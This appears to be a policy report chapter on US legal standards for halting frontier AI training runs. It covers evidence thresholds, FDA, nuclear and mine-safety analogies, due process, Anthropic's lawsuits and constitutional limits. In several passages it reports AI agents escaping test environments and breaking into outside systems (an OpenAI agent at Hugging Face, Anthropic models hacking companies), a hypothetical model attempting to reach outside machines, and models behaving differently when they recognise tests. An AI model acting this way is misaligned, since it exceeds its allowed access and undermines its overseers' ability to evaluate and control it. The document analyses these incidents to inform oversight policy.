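Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the session ends. He said on 9 November that "it can be done in a lame duck session", the period between an election and the start of the new Congress. On 18 November House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus, their fourth-highest House position. As of 26 November his bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu opposes any federal law that would prevent states from setting stricter rules, so he would have trouble supporting the FRONTIER Act as introduced. He is drafting a separate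 bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

If neither bill passes by 3 January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. As of 29 November, Trahan had not released the full text of her new bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It is therefore not yet clear whether the bill keeps the emergency power unchanged, or whether it still defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations.

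## How much evidence should be required

The FRONTIER Act does not define the "adequate evidence" that the Secretary of Commerce would need to defend an order at a hearing. For decades, other American regulators have stopped dangerous work in progress, and one of them, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), uses the same phrase. Their rules suggest that an authority should be able to stop a training run for a few days on fairly thin evidence, but should need much more to keep it stopped for months.

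### From suspicion to clear proof

An evidentiary threshold is how strong the evidence must be before an authority may act. American law uses several, listed here from the least demanding to the most:

- Reasonable suspicion requires specific facts that point to a danger, as opposed to a hunch. In the hypothetical case, a credible report of the break-ins from an employee would probably be enough.
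- Reasonable cause requires enough facts for a sensible person to believe that the danger exists, even if other explanations remain possible.
- Adequate evidence, in the NRC's practice, is "reliable, probative, and substantial (but not preponderant)", as quoted in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015).
- A preponderance of the evidence makes a claim more likely than not. This is the usual standard in civil lawsuits.
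- Clear and convincing evidence makes a claim highly probable.

The lower thresholds overlap, and only the preponderance standard converts easily to a number (just over 50%). Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can ask for mitigation measures when there is a "serious and substantiated concern", a threshold that seems close to adequate evidence.

If a court gave "adequate evidence" the meaning it has in nuclear law, the Secretary could win a hearing without showing that the alleged danger was more likely than not to exist. A judge would not have to adopt that meaning, but another part of the bill supports it. Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, people who sue a licensed inspector after a catastrophe would need "clear and convincing evidence" of wilful misconduct, so the drafters evidently knew how to set a high standard when they wanted one.

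The word "imminent" describes what an authority has to prove, not how strong its evidence must be, so it does not belong on this list. For example, officials could have overwhelming evidence that a model will be dangerous in a year, or weak evidence that it will attack a hospital tonight.

The strength of the evidence is also easy to confuse with the size of the risk. Suppose a law allowed a halt whenever continued training carried at least a 1% chance of disaster. Under the preponderance standard, the authority would have to persuade a judge that the chance was probably 1% or more, not that the disaster itself was probable. If courts confused the two, they would block almost every halt, since hardly anyone could prove that a half-trained model will more likely than not cause a catastrophe.

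### Stopping a drug trial

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency can impose a "clinical hold", which the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 312.42 Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) defines as an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend an ongoing one.

The FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists the grounds for putting a clinical trial on hold. The most obvious is that people in the trial face "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury". But the FDA can also impose a hold because the company has not supplied enough information to assess the risk. One of the FDA's examples is a drug whose toxicology studies were poor and hard to interpret, and showed a warning sign that nobody had studied properly.

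A power to stop work for lack of information would suit the hypothetical run, because on day 30 nobody knows whether the break-ins reflect the model's skill or a fault in the test environment. An AI regulator with the FDA's power could order a hold based on that uncertainty alone. The drawback is that a regulator can always find something it does not know about a frontier model. Congress could reduce this problem by allowing such a hold only after an alarming result that the company cannot explain.

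The FDA's standard of proof for halting a drug trial varies. Its guidance on misconduct by the people who run trials refers to "credible evidence" of serious violations. The Code of Federal Regulations sets a higher bar for permanently ending a mid-stage or late-stage application because the drug does not work, which the agency may propose only with "convincing evidence".

The FDA can impose a clinical hold by telephone. Officials first try to resolve the problem with the company, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. They must send written reasons within 30 days of imposing the hold. Once the company has answered every point, the FDA has 30 days to respond, but the trial remains on hold even if the agency misses that deadline. A company that disagrees can ask for reconsideration and suggest that the FDA consult outside experts, but the whole process takes place inside the agency.

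The regulations also require the company to stop any trials in which it determines that its drug presents an unreasonable and significant risk. It must do so within five working days of deciding that they should end, and send the FDA a full report. A similar rule for AI would improve on SB 1047, which let each developer write its own conditions for a shutdown. The developer would still judge whether its model had met the legal condition, but it could not choose a condition that no model would ever meet.

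### Orders at nuclear plants

A Nuclear Regulatory Commission order normally takes effect only after the recipient has had a chance to contest it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 2.202 Orders*, the agency can make an order effective immediately if public health, safety or interest requires it, or if a violation was wilful.

The recipient can ask a presiding officer to lift the order's immediate effect on the ground that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". It must produce evidence for this, but the NRC's staff must then persuade the officer that the order is justified. In 2005 a licensing board said the staff needed adequate evidence both that the company had violated a requirement and that the violation was wilful or posed a risk requiring immediate action.

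The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff have five days to reply to a challenge, and the officer generally has to decide within 15. The order stays in force throughout, and even if the officer sides with the company, it remains in force until the Commission has considered the matter. The Commission acknowledged in 1992 that people could lose their jobs before anyone had ruled on the order against them, but it gave more weight to health and safety.

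For AI, Congress could reasonably copy the NRC's standard of evidence without copying all of its procedure. The NRC supervises companies under detailed safety rules, so its staff can often point to a specific violation. An AI regulator may have only a worrying test result. Because the danger would then be less certain, there is a stronger case for letting someone independent quickly lift an order to stop training.

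### Orders in mines

Under the U.S. Code's *Mineral Lands and Mining*, a federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can stop work on the spot. The inspector must determine how far the dangerous area extends and order people out of it until the danger is gone. The order must describe the danger in detail. The mine's operator has 30 days to apply for review, and neither the review commission nor a court can grant temporary relief from the order.

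The law defines an imminent danger as one that could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously injure somebody before anyone can correct it. This definition is clearer than the FRONTIER Act's "present or impending catastrophic risk" because it compares the time until the harm with the time needed to fix the problem. The danger is imminent if spies might steal a checkpoint next month and better security would take three months to build, but not if the company could secure the checkpoint by tomorrow.

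Nakamura's opinion in *Secretary of Labor v. Jim Walter Resources, Inc.*, a case before the federal mine safety commission, explains how much evidence an inspector needs. In August 2012 an inspector at a coal mine in Alabama measured more than 5% methane in a hole in the roof. Methane is explosive at concentrations between 5% and 15%. Two people with him got the same result with their own detectors. The inspector had also seen a vehicle moving nearby that could give off sparks, so he ordered the miners out.

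Nakamura upheld the order despite the company's argument that the vehicle was unlikely to produce a spark in exactly the right place. The government had to prove by a preponderance of the evidence that the inspector had reasonably concluded, from the information available to him, that an imminent danger existed. It did not have to calculate the probability of an explosion.

Two other commissioners would have required less evidence. They thought an explosive concentration of methane where miners work or travel justified the order without any evidence of a spark, since a coal mine always contains possible sources of ignition. The same disagreement could arise over AI if an authority had good evidence that a model can break into computer networks but no evidence of how it would come to attack a real one.

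The evidence required should depend on the stage of training. During pre-training, the authority should have to identify a plausible route to harm, such as theft of the weights or use of a checkpoint. During reinforcement learning, the model may be using tools and could cause harm during the run itself. Evidence of a dangerous ability should then be enough for a short halt, unless the company can show that the model cannot reach anything outside its training environment.

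Mining law also sets a fixed limit for methane, well below the concentration at which it can explode. Workers must test the air at each working place every 20 minutes during a shift, and miners must leave if methane reaches 1.5%. A hold point based on a model's capabilities could provide a similar margin of safety. It would be harder to set, because chemists know when methane becomes explosive, but nobody has established what success rate at hacking makes a model dangerous.

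Mining law has a separate procedure for slower dangers. It applies when a condition is not yet an imminent danger, existing technology cannot correct it, and nobody can give reasonable assurance that further mining will not make it imminent. The inspector issues a notice, and the Secretary of Labor can close the area after an investigation and a chance for a public hearing. Much of pre-training fits this description, because a model that cannot yet hurt anyone may become more dangerous as training continues. Congress could create a similar procedure for AI, so that officials would not have to interpret "imminent" too broadly to cover these cases.

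### When an agency has to ask a court

An authority that cannot issue its own orders has to ask a judge for an injunction. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a party seeking an injunction before trial must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships favours the injunction, and that the injunction is in the public interest.

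Some courts used an easier test when the National Labor Relations Board sought an injunction. Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Holds That Traditional Four-Part Preliminary Injunction Standard Applies* explains that these courts asked whether there was "reasonable cause" to believe that an employer had broken labour law and whether an injunction would be "just and proper". NCLA (2024), a legal group that supported Starbucks against the Board, complained that this test let the Board stop a company's conduct without showing that the company had probably broken the law.

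In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled for Starbucks by eight votes to one, holding that the National Labor Relations Board must meet the four-part test from *Winter* to get a preliminary injunction, according to SCOTUSblog's *Starbucks Corp. v. McKinney*. The ruling affects other agencies too, because the majority presumed that the traditional criteria apply, as quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rejects Lower Standard For Preliminary Injunctions* (2024). An agency that wanted an easier test for stopping a training run would need a statute that clearly provided one.

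The FRONTIER Act would require a judge to enforce an emergency order against a company that disobeyed it, even without proof of irreparable harm. In other cases, an agency would have to show that the company had probably violated some legal rule. Excellent evidence that a model is dangerous would not meet that requirement if the law allowed the company to train it.

### What a training run can show

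During a run, the most direct evidence is usually a test of a checkpoint, but a small test gives only a rough estimate of what the model can do. If a model succeeds in 6 of 20 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 12% to 54%.

This uncertainty matters when the law sets a fixed limit. Under the hypothetical licence described earlier, the company had to test the model at least 20 times and stop if it broke in on more than a quarter of those attempts. With 20 attempts, a model with a true success rate of 20% would exceed that limit by chance about one time in five. A model with a true rate of 30%, which should fail the test, would pass about four times in ten.

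More attempts would reduce these errors and cause little disruption compared with a long halt. But they would not help if the test environment were faulty, because every attempt would have the same fault. A better check is to build a second network, about as hard to break into as the first, and run the test there. If the model's true success rate were 30%, the chance of 20 failures in a row would be less than one in 1,000. Twenty failures on the second network would therefore be strong evidence that something had gone wrong in the original test.

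A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and OpenAI recommends limits on how often a model in training does so. An authority should therefore give more weight to an alarming result than to a reassuring one. A model that breaks into a properly built test network has the ability to do it, but a model that fails may lack the ability or may not have used it.

Tests are less reliable as evidence of what a model would do if left alone. The hypothetical model tried to reach a machine outside its test environment. It might do the same on a real network, or it might have tried only because it had identified its surroundings as simulated.

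Investigators can use logs to resolve some of these doubts. Logs can record the commands a model gave and the machines it contacted, which can help investigators tell a real software flaw from a mistake by the testers. Logs from reinforcement learning may also reveal dangerous behaviour that nobody was testing for. The company controls the logs and could delete them, whether innocently or to hide evidence, so an authority should first order the company to preserve them along with the checkpoint.

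In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators in their companies. An evaluator who watches a test could confirm the result, as the two extra methane readings did in Alabama, and the company and the regulator would then have less to argue about. But unless the law or their contracts allow evaluators to report to the government, they could know about a dangerous result while the regulator still had no evidence.

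### The Hugging Face intrusion

An incident outside the company can provide stronger evidence than any test, but by then a halt may be too late to prevent the harm. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the main dates of an incident in which an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face. The agent used two OpenAI models, one of them an advanced internal prototype, and entered several outside systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI acknowledged that the agent was its own and said it had deliberately left safeguards off during the test. Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July.

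On 16 July there was ample evidence of an attack, but an authority relying on the public disclosure could not have ordered anyone to stop, because it would not have known whose model was involved. Five days later, OpenAI's own statement would have been enough to establish what had happened, even under the clear and convincing standard. The remaining question was whether the danger continued. OpenAI could have argued that it only needed to end the test and switch the safeguards back on.

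The FDA's approach would have made a temporary hold easy to justify on 21 July, because outsiders did not yet have enough information to judge the risk of another escape. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published its independent investigation on 26 August, almost six weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure. Under the NRC's approach, staff would have had adequate evidence of the escape but would also have needed a rule that OpenAI had violated.

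If the test mine inspectors use had covered serious damage to computer systems as well as injuries, it would have been easy to meet while the agent was loose. Once OpenAI had stopped the agent, an inspector would have needed reason to expect that another escape would happen before the company could repair its test environments.

The FRONTIER Act would have set the hardest test. Lau and colleagues describe intrusions into technology companies, with no deaths or billion-dollar losses. As with the hypothetical break-ins, the Secretary would have needed evidence that the model could do far more damage elsewhere.

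Any order would also have had to fit the evidence. The agent escaped during an evaluation, so the evidence supported stopping similar evaluations, and perhaps reinforcement learning in environments with the same weaknesses. It was a much weaker basis for interrupting the pre-training of a different model.

On 30 July Anthropic also reported that its models had hacked three companies during security tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. A fault in the environment can therefore make a result more worrying. In the hypothetical run, the fault that the company's staff suspect might have made the break-ins artificially easy, or it might have given the model access to real machines. The authority should find out which before it treats the fault as a reason for less concern.

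### A break-even sum

A simple calculation helps show how likely a disaster must be to justify a halt. Let C be the cost of the halt, L the loss it might prevent, and p the probability that it prevents that loss. A halt is worthwhile when pL is greater than C, so the break-even probability is C divided by L.

A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could halt a training run for at most 45 days. A run on 100,000 processors would lose 45 × 24 × 100,000, or 108 million, processor-hours in that time. The value of a processor-hour depends on the chip and the contract, so the table uses three assumed prices.

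| Assumed price per processor-hour | Cost of the halt | Break-even probability for a $1 billion loss | Break-even probability for a $100 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $108 million | 10.8% | 0.11% |
| $2 | $216 million | 21.6% | 0.22% |
| $4 | $432 million | 43.2% | 0.43% |

For the cheaper hypothetical run, where a 45-day halt would cost about $45 million, the break-even probabilities would be 4.5% and 0.045%.

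Every figure in the table is below 50%. If the law required proof that a disaster was more likely than not, it would prevent many halts that were worth their cost. For a potential loss of $100 billion, it would prevent nearly all of them.

The probability p is easy to overestimate because it is the chance that a halt prevents the loss, which is smaller than the chance that the model is dangerous. Suppose continuing a run carries a 2% chance of a $1 billion loss, and a halt would prevent half of such losses. Then p is 1%, and the halt is not worth its cost at any of the prices in the table. A halt that only delays the run may prevent nothing, so it has to give somebody time to repair the test environment, secure the weights or find out what the model can do.

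Short halts are much easier to justify. At $2 an hour, stopping for three days to repeat a test would cost $14.4 million, which would break even if the probability of a $1 billion loss were 1.4%. If the new test showed that the first result was a mistake, the company could resume after losing three days instead of 45.

The calculation is less useful for the largest losses. At $2 an hour and a potential loss of $100 billion, the authority would have to decide whether p was above or below about one in 460, and a test of 20 attempts cannot measure a probability that small. An official could also justify almost any halt by imagining a larger disaster. If the potential loss were $10 trillion, a chance of one in 46,000 would be enough to justify a halt. The law should therefore require solid evidence of particular facts, such as a dangerous ability and a plausible route to harm, before anyone does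 the calculation.

The sum counts only idle processors in C, so it omits staff costs, the company's lost lead over its competitors and the delay to public benefits. But C is too high if the company can use its chips for other work. L puts a dollar value on deaths and injuries, which many people would refuse to do. The company pays for the halt, while strangers would suffer most of the harm from a disaster, and the company might be unable to compensate them. A developer that keeps its checkpoint can usually resume after a mistaken halt, but nobody can reverse a catastrophe. These last points favour stopping somewhat earlier than the sum alone would justify.

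The authority should compare a halt with the next best restriction, because comparing it with doing nothing can also be misleading. If most of the danger comes from staff using a checkpoint, withdrawing their access to it might prevent nearly the same loss with far less disruption.

### Raising the threshold as the halt gets longer

An order should require more evidence the more it burdens the company and the harder it is to reverse. On day 30, an employee's credible report should be enough to justify an order to preserve the checkpoint and logs and to repeat the test on a separate network within three days. Pre-training could continue in the meantime if the weights were well protected. The 200 engineers should stop using their copy, because it might have the same hacking ability and stopping would be a small burden on the company.

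If the model also broke into the second network, and the logs ruled out an obvious mistake, the authority would have enough evidence of a dangerous ability. It could then block reinforcement learning and extend the restriction on internal use. It should also stop pre-training if it had similar evidence that someone could steal the weights, or that the model would become dangerous before the company could make it safe.

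To keep the run stopped beyond 45 days, the authority should have to show by a preponderance of the evidence that resuming would create the risk described in the law. By then the authority would have had time to examine the model, and the company would have lost a large sum. The FRONTIER Act requires a new finding for each 90-day renewal but does not specify a standard of proof, which Congress could add. If Congress ever allowed an authority to order a model's weights deleted, it should require clear and convincing evidence, because deletion is irreversible.

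## What process a developer is owed

Once an authority has enough evidence to stop a training run, it must decide when to let the company respond. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits the federal government from taking away a person's liberty or property without "due process of law", and courts have held that this protection covers corporations. The government must usually tell a company what it is accused of and let it respond before acting, but in an emergency officials can act first and hear the company soon afterwards. The FRONTIER Act's timetable for hearings would probably survive a due process challenge, but its limits on court review might not.

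### When the government can act first

A halt order affects a company's property because it prevents the company from using chips it owns or rents. Under a licensing law, the company's rights would depend partly on the licence. A company that already has permission to train has more to lose legally than one still waiting for it, and a company stopped at a hold point could fall in between. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers due process a minor obstacle to licensing frontier AI but advises lawmakers to specify what a developer is entitled to and when the entitlement begins.

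To decide how much process someone is owed, American courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a man's disability benefits before giving him a full hearing. Judges weigh three factors:

- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the government's procedure will lead to a mistake, and how much extra safeguards would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the burden of providing those safeguards.

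Courts usually require a hearing before the government acts, even when it cites national security. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Garcia (2026) wrote for a federal appeals court that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai, a maker of laser sensors, the unclassified evidence and let it reply, at least in writing, before putting it on a public list of "Chinese military companies". To delay these steps until after the listing, the government needed a "showing of particularized need". Garcia contrasted the case with the seizure of a yacht, whose owner could have hidden it or sailed it away if officials had warned him. Hesai did not have to prove that its reply would have changed the Pentagon's mind.

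Orders to stop dangerous work are easier to justify. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981), coal companies challenged a law that required inspectors to stop surface mining immediately if it put the public in imminent danger or threatened significant, imminent environmental harm. The Supreme Court upheld the law, accepting that public safety can justify acting before a hearing and finding the law's criteria specific enough to limit mistakes. Operators could ask for temporary relief from an order, and the government had to answer within five days. The FRONTIER Act's definition of an imminent catastrophic risk is much vaguer, so a developer could argue that *Hodel* gives the Secretary of Commerce less support.

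In the hypothetical case, a halt would be expensive for the company but reversible. The risk of a mistake is high on day 30 because nobody has repeated the test. The company knows its test environment far better than any official, so even a day's exchange of letters might expose an obvious error.

The government's interest in acting quickly depends on what the model is doing. During pre-training, a day's delay lets the company complete only another 1% of the planned training, so the authority should normally give it a day or two to respond before ordering a halt. If the model were attacking outside computers during reinforcement learning, even an hour's delay could defeat the purpose of the order, and the authority could stop the run before hearing from the company.

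An order to preserve the checkpoint and logs could also come without warning, since a warning would give the company time to delete them and obeying would be only a small burden. The text of the FRONTIER Act before the U.S. House of Representatives does not provide for this, because the emergency orders it allows can only suspend or restrict work on a model.

### How soon the hearing must follow

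A government that acts before holding a hearing has to hold one promptly afterwards. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after a test found a drug in his horse. The Supreme Court held that the state could suspend him before a hearing because it had good reason to believe he was at fault. But the law did not ensure a prompt hearing afterwards, so a trainer could serve the whole suspension before anyone decided whether he deserved it. The Court ruled that this violated his right to due process.

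The Court was more tolerant of delay in *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988). A federal banking agency had suspended a bank president whom a grand jury had charged with crimes. The law gave the agency 30 days to hold a hearing and another 60 to decide. The Court unanimously accepted a wait of up to 90 days, partly because the grand jury's charges made it less likely that the suspension was baseless. It said a long enough delay could still be unconstitutional, depending on the harm to the person, the reason for the delay and the chance that the original decision was wrong.

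The FRONTIER Act would require a hearing and a decision within 30 days of the company's request, a third of the time allowed in *Mallen*. The company would also see all the information the Secretary had relied on, which is more than Garcia required for Hesai. But nobody outside the government would have to check the evidence before a provisional order took effect, and the Secretary could appoint the hearing officer. American law often lets an agency both investigate and judge a case, so this appointment would probably not invalidate the procedure, although an independent officer would make mistakes less likely.

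The greater danger is that the Secretary might miss the deadline. The provisional order could then stay in force for up to 45 days without a hearing, much like the suspension in *Barry*. Because the bill requires a prompt hearing, a court would probably find that the Secretary had violated the law, rather than that the law was unconstitutional. But that ruling would help a company with idle chips only if a judge could act in time.

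### Anthropic's two lawsuits

The closest recent test of these rules for a frontier developer is Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. Anthropic refused to let the department use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced that companies doing business with the military could not deal commercially with Anthropic. The department then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. These actions did not stop Anthropic from training models, but it sued in two courts over whether the government could take them without first hearing from the company.

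Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Her final decision, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), followed on 27 August. She held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond, because the government had not shown any urgency. In the weeks around the "supply chain risk" designation, officials had proposed declaring Anthropic essential to national security and had kept negotiating a contract with it.

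The government's main fear was that Anthropic might disable or alter its models during a military operation. By the time of the ruling, nobody disputed that Anthropic lacked the access to do this to models already in use. Lin concluded that the company could have cleared up the misunderstanding if officials had asked. An agency could easily make a similar mistake by halting a training run over a test that it misunderstood and that the company's engineers could have explained in an afternoon.

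Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising the government's views on AI. She ruled that the designation also violated the statute the department had relied on.

The other lawsuit, in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, concerned a different procurement law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the designation during the case. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in how the military obtained AI during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation, two to one.

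Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority excused the lack of a prior hearing because the matter was urgent. The majority noted that the war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute, and the government's continued use of Claude did not change the judges' view. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, they also relied on the fact that the Pentagon had promptly given its reasons and let Anthropic contest them. They rejected the free speech claim, reasoning that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its advocacy.

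Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the majority had interpreted the procurement law too broadly. She argued that Congress was concerned with threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries and did not mean to cover an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

The rulings can coexist because they concern different statutes. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* notes that the law in the California case requires a risk of sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might manipulate a product. But the courts also disagreed about whether largely the same events were urgent. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC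 v. United States Department of War*.

The D.C. Circuit's approach is worrying for a developer whose run the government has halted. If a war elsewhere is enough to make a dispute over contract terms urgent, officials could probably persuade the same judges that a dangerous checkpoint is urgent too. The court might also see the cost of idle chips as a "contained" financial harm.

### Limits on court review under the FRONTIER Act

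The FRONTIER Act would send most lawsuits over emergency orders to the federal district court in Washington, which has to follow the D.C. Circuit's decisions. A company could challenge a final order there, and the judge would have to set a schedule within 10 days. The training run would stay stopped during the case unless the judge ordered otherwise. The judge could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

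Ordinary court review of a provisional order would have to wait for a final order. If the provisional order lapsed without a final order, the bill would not let a court review it afterward. A mistaken order could therefore leave the hypothetical company's chips idle for weeks without any judge deciding whether the evidence supported the order.

*Hodel* does not settle whether this is constitutional, because the mining companies in that case had access to the courts as well as prompt hearings. The government's best precedent is probably *Yakus v. United States* (1944), in which the Supreme Court let Congress send challenges to wartime price controls to a special court. That court could not suspend the controls while it considered a challenge, but it could eventually rule on whether they were valid. Judges might therefore accept a law that delays their review of an order by a few weeks but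 object to one that could prevent review entirely.

The bill's exception for constitutional claims covers a claim that section 8 itself, or "the structure or authority of the Secretary under this Act", violates the Constitution. It does not clearly cover a claim that a particular order is unconstitutional, for example because the Secretary issued it to punish a company for criticising the government. Anthropic won in California partly on a claim of that kind. Courts usually require very clear wording before concluding that Congress has barred constitutional claims, so a judge might read the exception broadly.

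Congress could fix these problems without letting a company restart a dangerous run by filing a lawsuit. It could extend the exception to individual orders and allow courts to review a provisional order after it lapses. It could also let a judge suspend an order if the Secretary misses the hearing deadline.

### Whether training is speech

A developer could argue that a halt violates its freedom of speech. To win on this argument, it would have to show that computer code is speech, that training a model is also speech, and that the government's reason does not justify the halt.

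Courts have largely accepted that source code, the human-readable form of a program, can be speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program. A panel of the federal appeals court in California ruled for him in 1999, but the court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court accepted that programs can be speech but upheld an order against publishing one that broke the copy protection on DVDs. It reasoned that the government was restricting what the program did, not the ideas it communicated.

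It is harder to show that a training run is speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Also, Bernstein, Junger and Corley wanted to publish code for other people, whereas a halt order leaves engineers free to publish and discuss their code and only stops the machines from running it. A developer could reply that the government may not stop a printing press just because nobody has read the newspaper yet. This comparison is more convincing for a chatbot nearly ready for release than for a half-trained model the company may never show to anyone.

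Even if a court accepted that training is speech, it would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, as the courts did in *Junger* and *Corley*. The government would need a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and could not restrict much more speech than necessary. An order based on a model's ability to break into computers should pass this test, while one based on its political opinions should fail. A judge would find it harder to decide on an order based on what a model might tell someone about making a biological weapon, because the danger comes from the content of its answers.

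The speech argument could do more damage to the FRONTIER Act's limits on court review. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that film censors who wanted to ban a film had to go to court promptly, and could hold it up only briefly before a judge ruled. If training is speech, a 45-day halt that no court could ordinarily review would be hard to defend. Mark and Scher expect courts to uphold a licensing system for frontier models even if the First Amendment applies, because the system would have procedural safeguards. A law without prompt access to a judge would lack one of the most important of those safeguards.

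### Whether a halt takes property

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. A company could claim that a halt takes its chips or its unfinished model. The main obstacle is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), in which landowners sought payment because a regional agency had stopped them from building near Lake Tahoe for 32 months. The Supreme Court held that a temporary ban on using property is not automatically a taking. Courts instead consider the ban's economic effect, how much it interferes with the owner's reasonable investment expectations, and the nature of the government's action.

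A 45-day provisional order is about a twentieth as long as the ban in *Tahoe-Sierra*, and the company can often use its chips for something else. A developer would answer that land keeps its value during a ban, but a checkpoint could be worth very little after a few months if competitors release better models. That risk makes repeated 90-day renewals more vulnerable to challenge than a single provisional order. The Court also warned that bans lasting more than a year deserve special scepticism. The government could reply that a company training at this scale in 2026 should have expected regulation.

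Deleting the model would give the company a stronger takings claim, because it would have nothing left to use. Even then, the government might not have to pay if the model was dangerous. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia destroy diseased cedar trees without paying for their lost value, because the disease threatened nearby apple orchards. A company that won would normally receive money, so the claim would do little to help it restart a run.

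### Whether Congress has given clear authority

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to exercise a power of great economic and political importance. The Supreme Court used this approach to block a pandemic ban on evictions in 2021 and to limit the regulation of power stations in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022).

A developer could argue that the power to stop any frontier training run is as important as the power to ban evictions nationwide. Mark and Scher agree that Congress would have to pass new legislation before an agency could license frontier AI. The government might answer that an order to one company is much smaller than a nationwide ban. But if an old statute allowed officials to halt one run because a model was dangerous, it would probably allow them to halt others for the same reason.

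In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that IEEPA, the statute behind most American sanctions, does not authorise tariffs. Three justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, while the other three thought ordinary methods of interpretation were enough. The ruling suggests that the Court is unwilling to find large new powers in general words, even in an emergency. That would make it harder to halt domestic training under the allocations power in the Defense Production Act, or by stretching the theory behind the June 2026 export directive.

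The tariff ruling would matter less if the President used IEEPA against a foreign company's training run in an American data centre. The statute expressly lets the President block transactions with foreigners but does not mention tariffs. The FRONTIER Act would avoid most of this dispute because it clearly authorises the Secretary to suspend development of a frontier model.

### Whether the President can act alone

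If no statute allowed a halt, the President might claim the power directly from the Constitution. President Truman tried something similar in 1952, during the Korean War, when he ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three. In the most influential opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a President's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress has decided.

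Congress has not decided whether a President can stop a frontier training run, so it is uncertain whether a court would uphold an order to do so. A developer would point out that the Defense Production Act gives the President specific, limited powers over industry, which suggests Congress did not expect a President to go beyond them. The President would have a much stronger case during an actual attack. If a model in an American data centre were disabling military networks, a judge would be reluctant to hold that the commander-in-chief had to wait for Congress.

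The FRONTIER Act would weaken the President's position because it would make section 8 the only federal route to a halt, even for the President. An emergency halt outside section 8 would then go against a decision of Congress. The President could still argue that Congress cannot take away the constitutional power to defend the country, but courts rarely accept such arguments.

In Anthropic's California case, Judge Lin ruled for the government on a separate claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers. That ruling would help only a little in defending a halt, because the President was directing federal agencies to stop using a company's products, which is much closer to his ordinary job than ordering a private company to stop its own work.

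### The developer's rights in the EU

If the European Commission tried to interrupt a run, the company would have similar rights under EU law. Under Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, an EU institution must hear a person or company before taking an individual measure against them, let them see their file, and give reasons for its decision. Article 94 of the AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models more specific rights, taken from a 2019 regulation on product safety checks. The Commission must normally give the company at least 10 working days to respond, and the hypothetical run would complete another 14% of its planned training in those two weeks.

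The Commission can act first if the matter is urgent, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in *Kadi* (2008), a case about freezing the assets of a man suspected of financing terrorism. It accepted that officials did not have to warn him, because he could have moved the money. But it annulled the measure as it applied to him, because officials had never told him what evidence they had.

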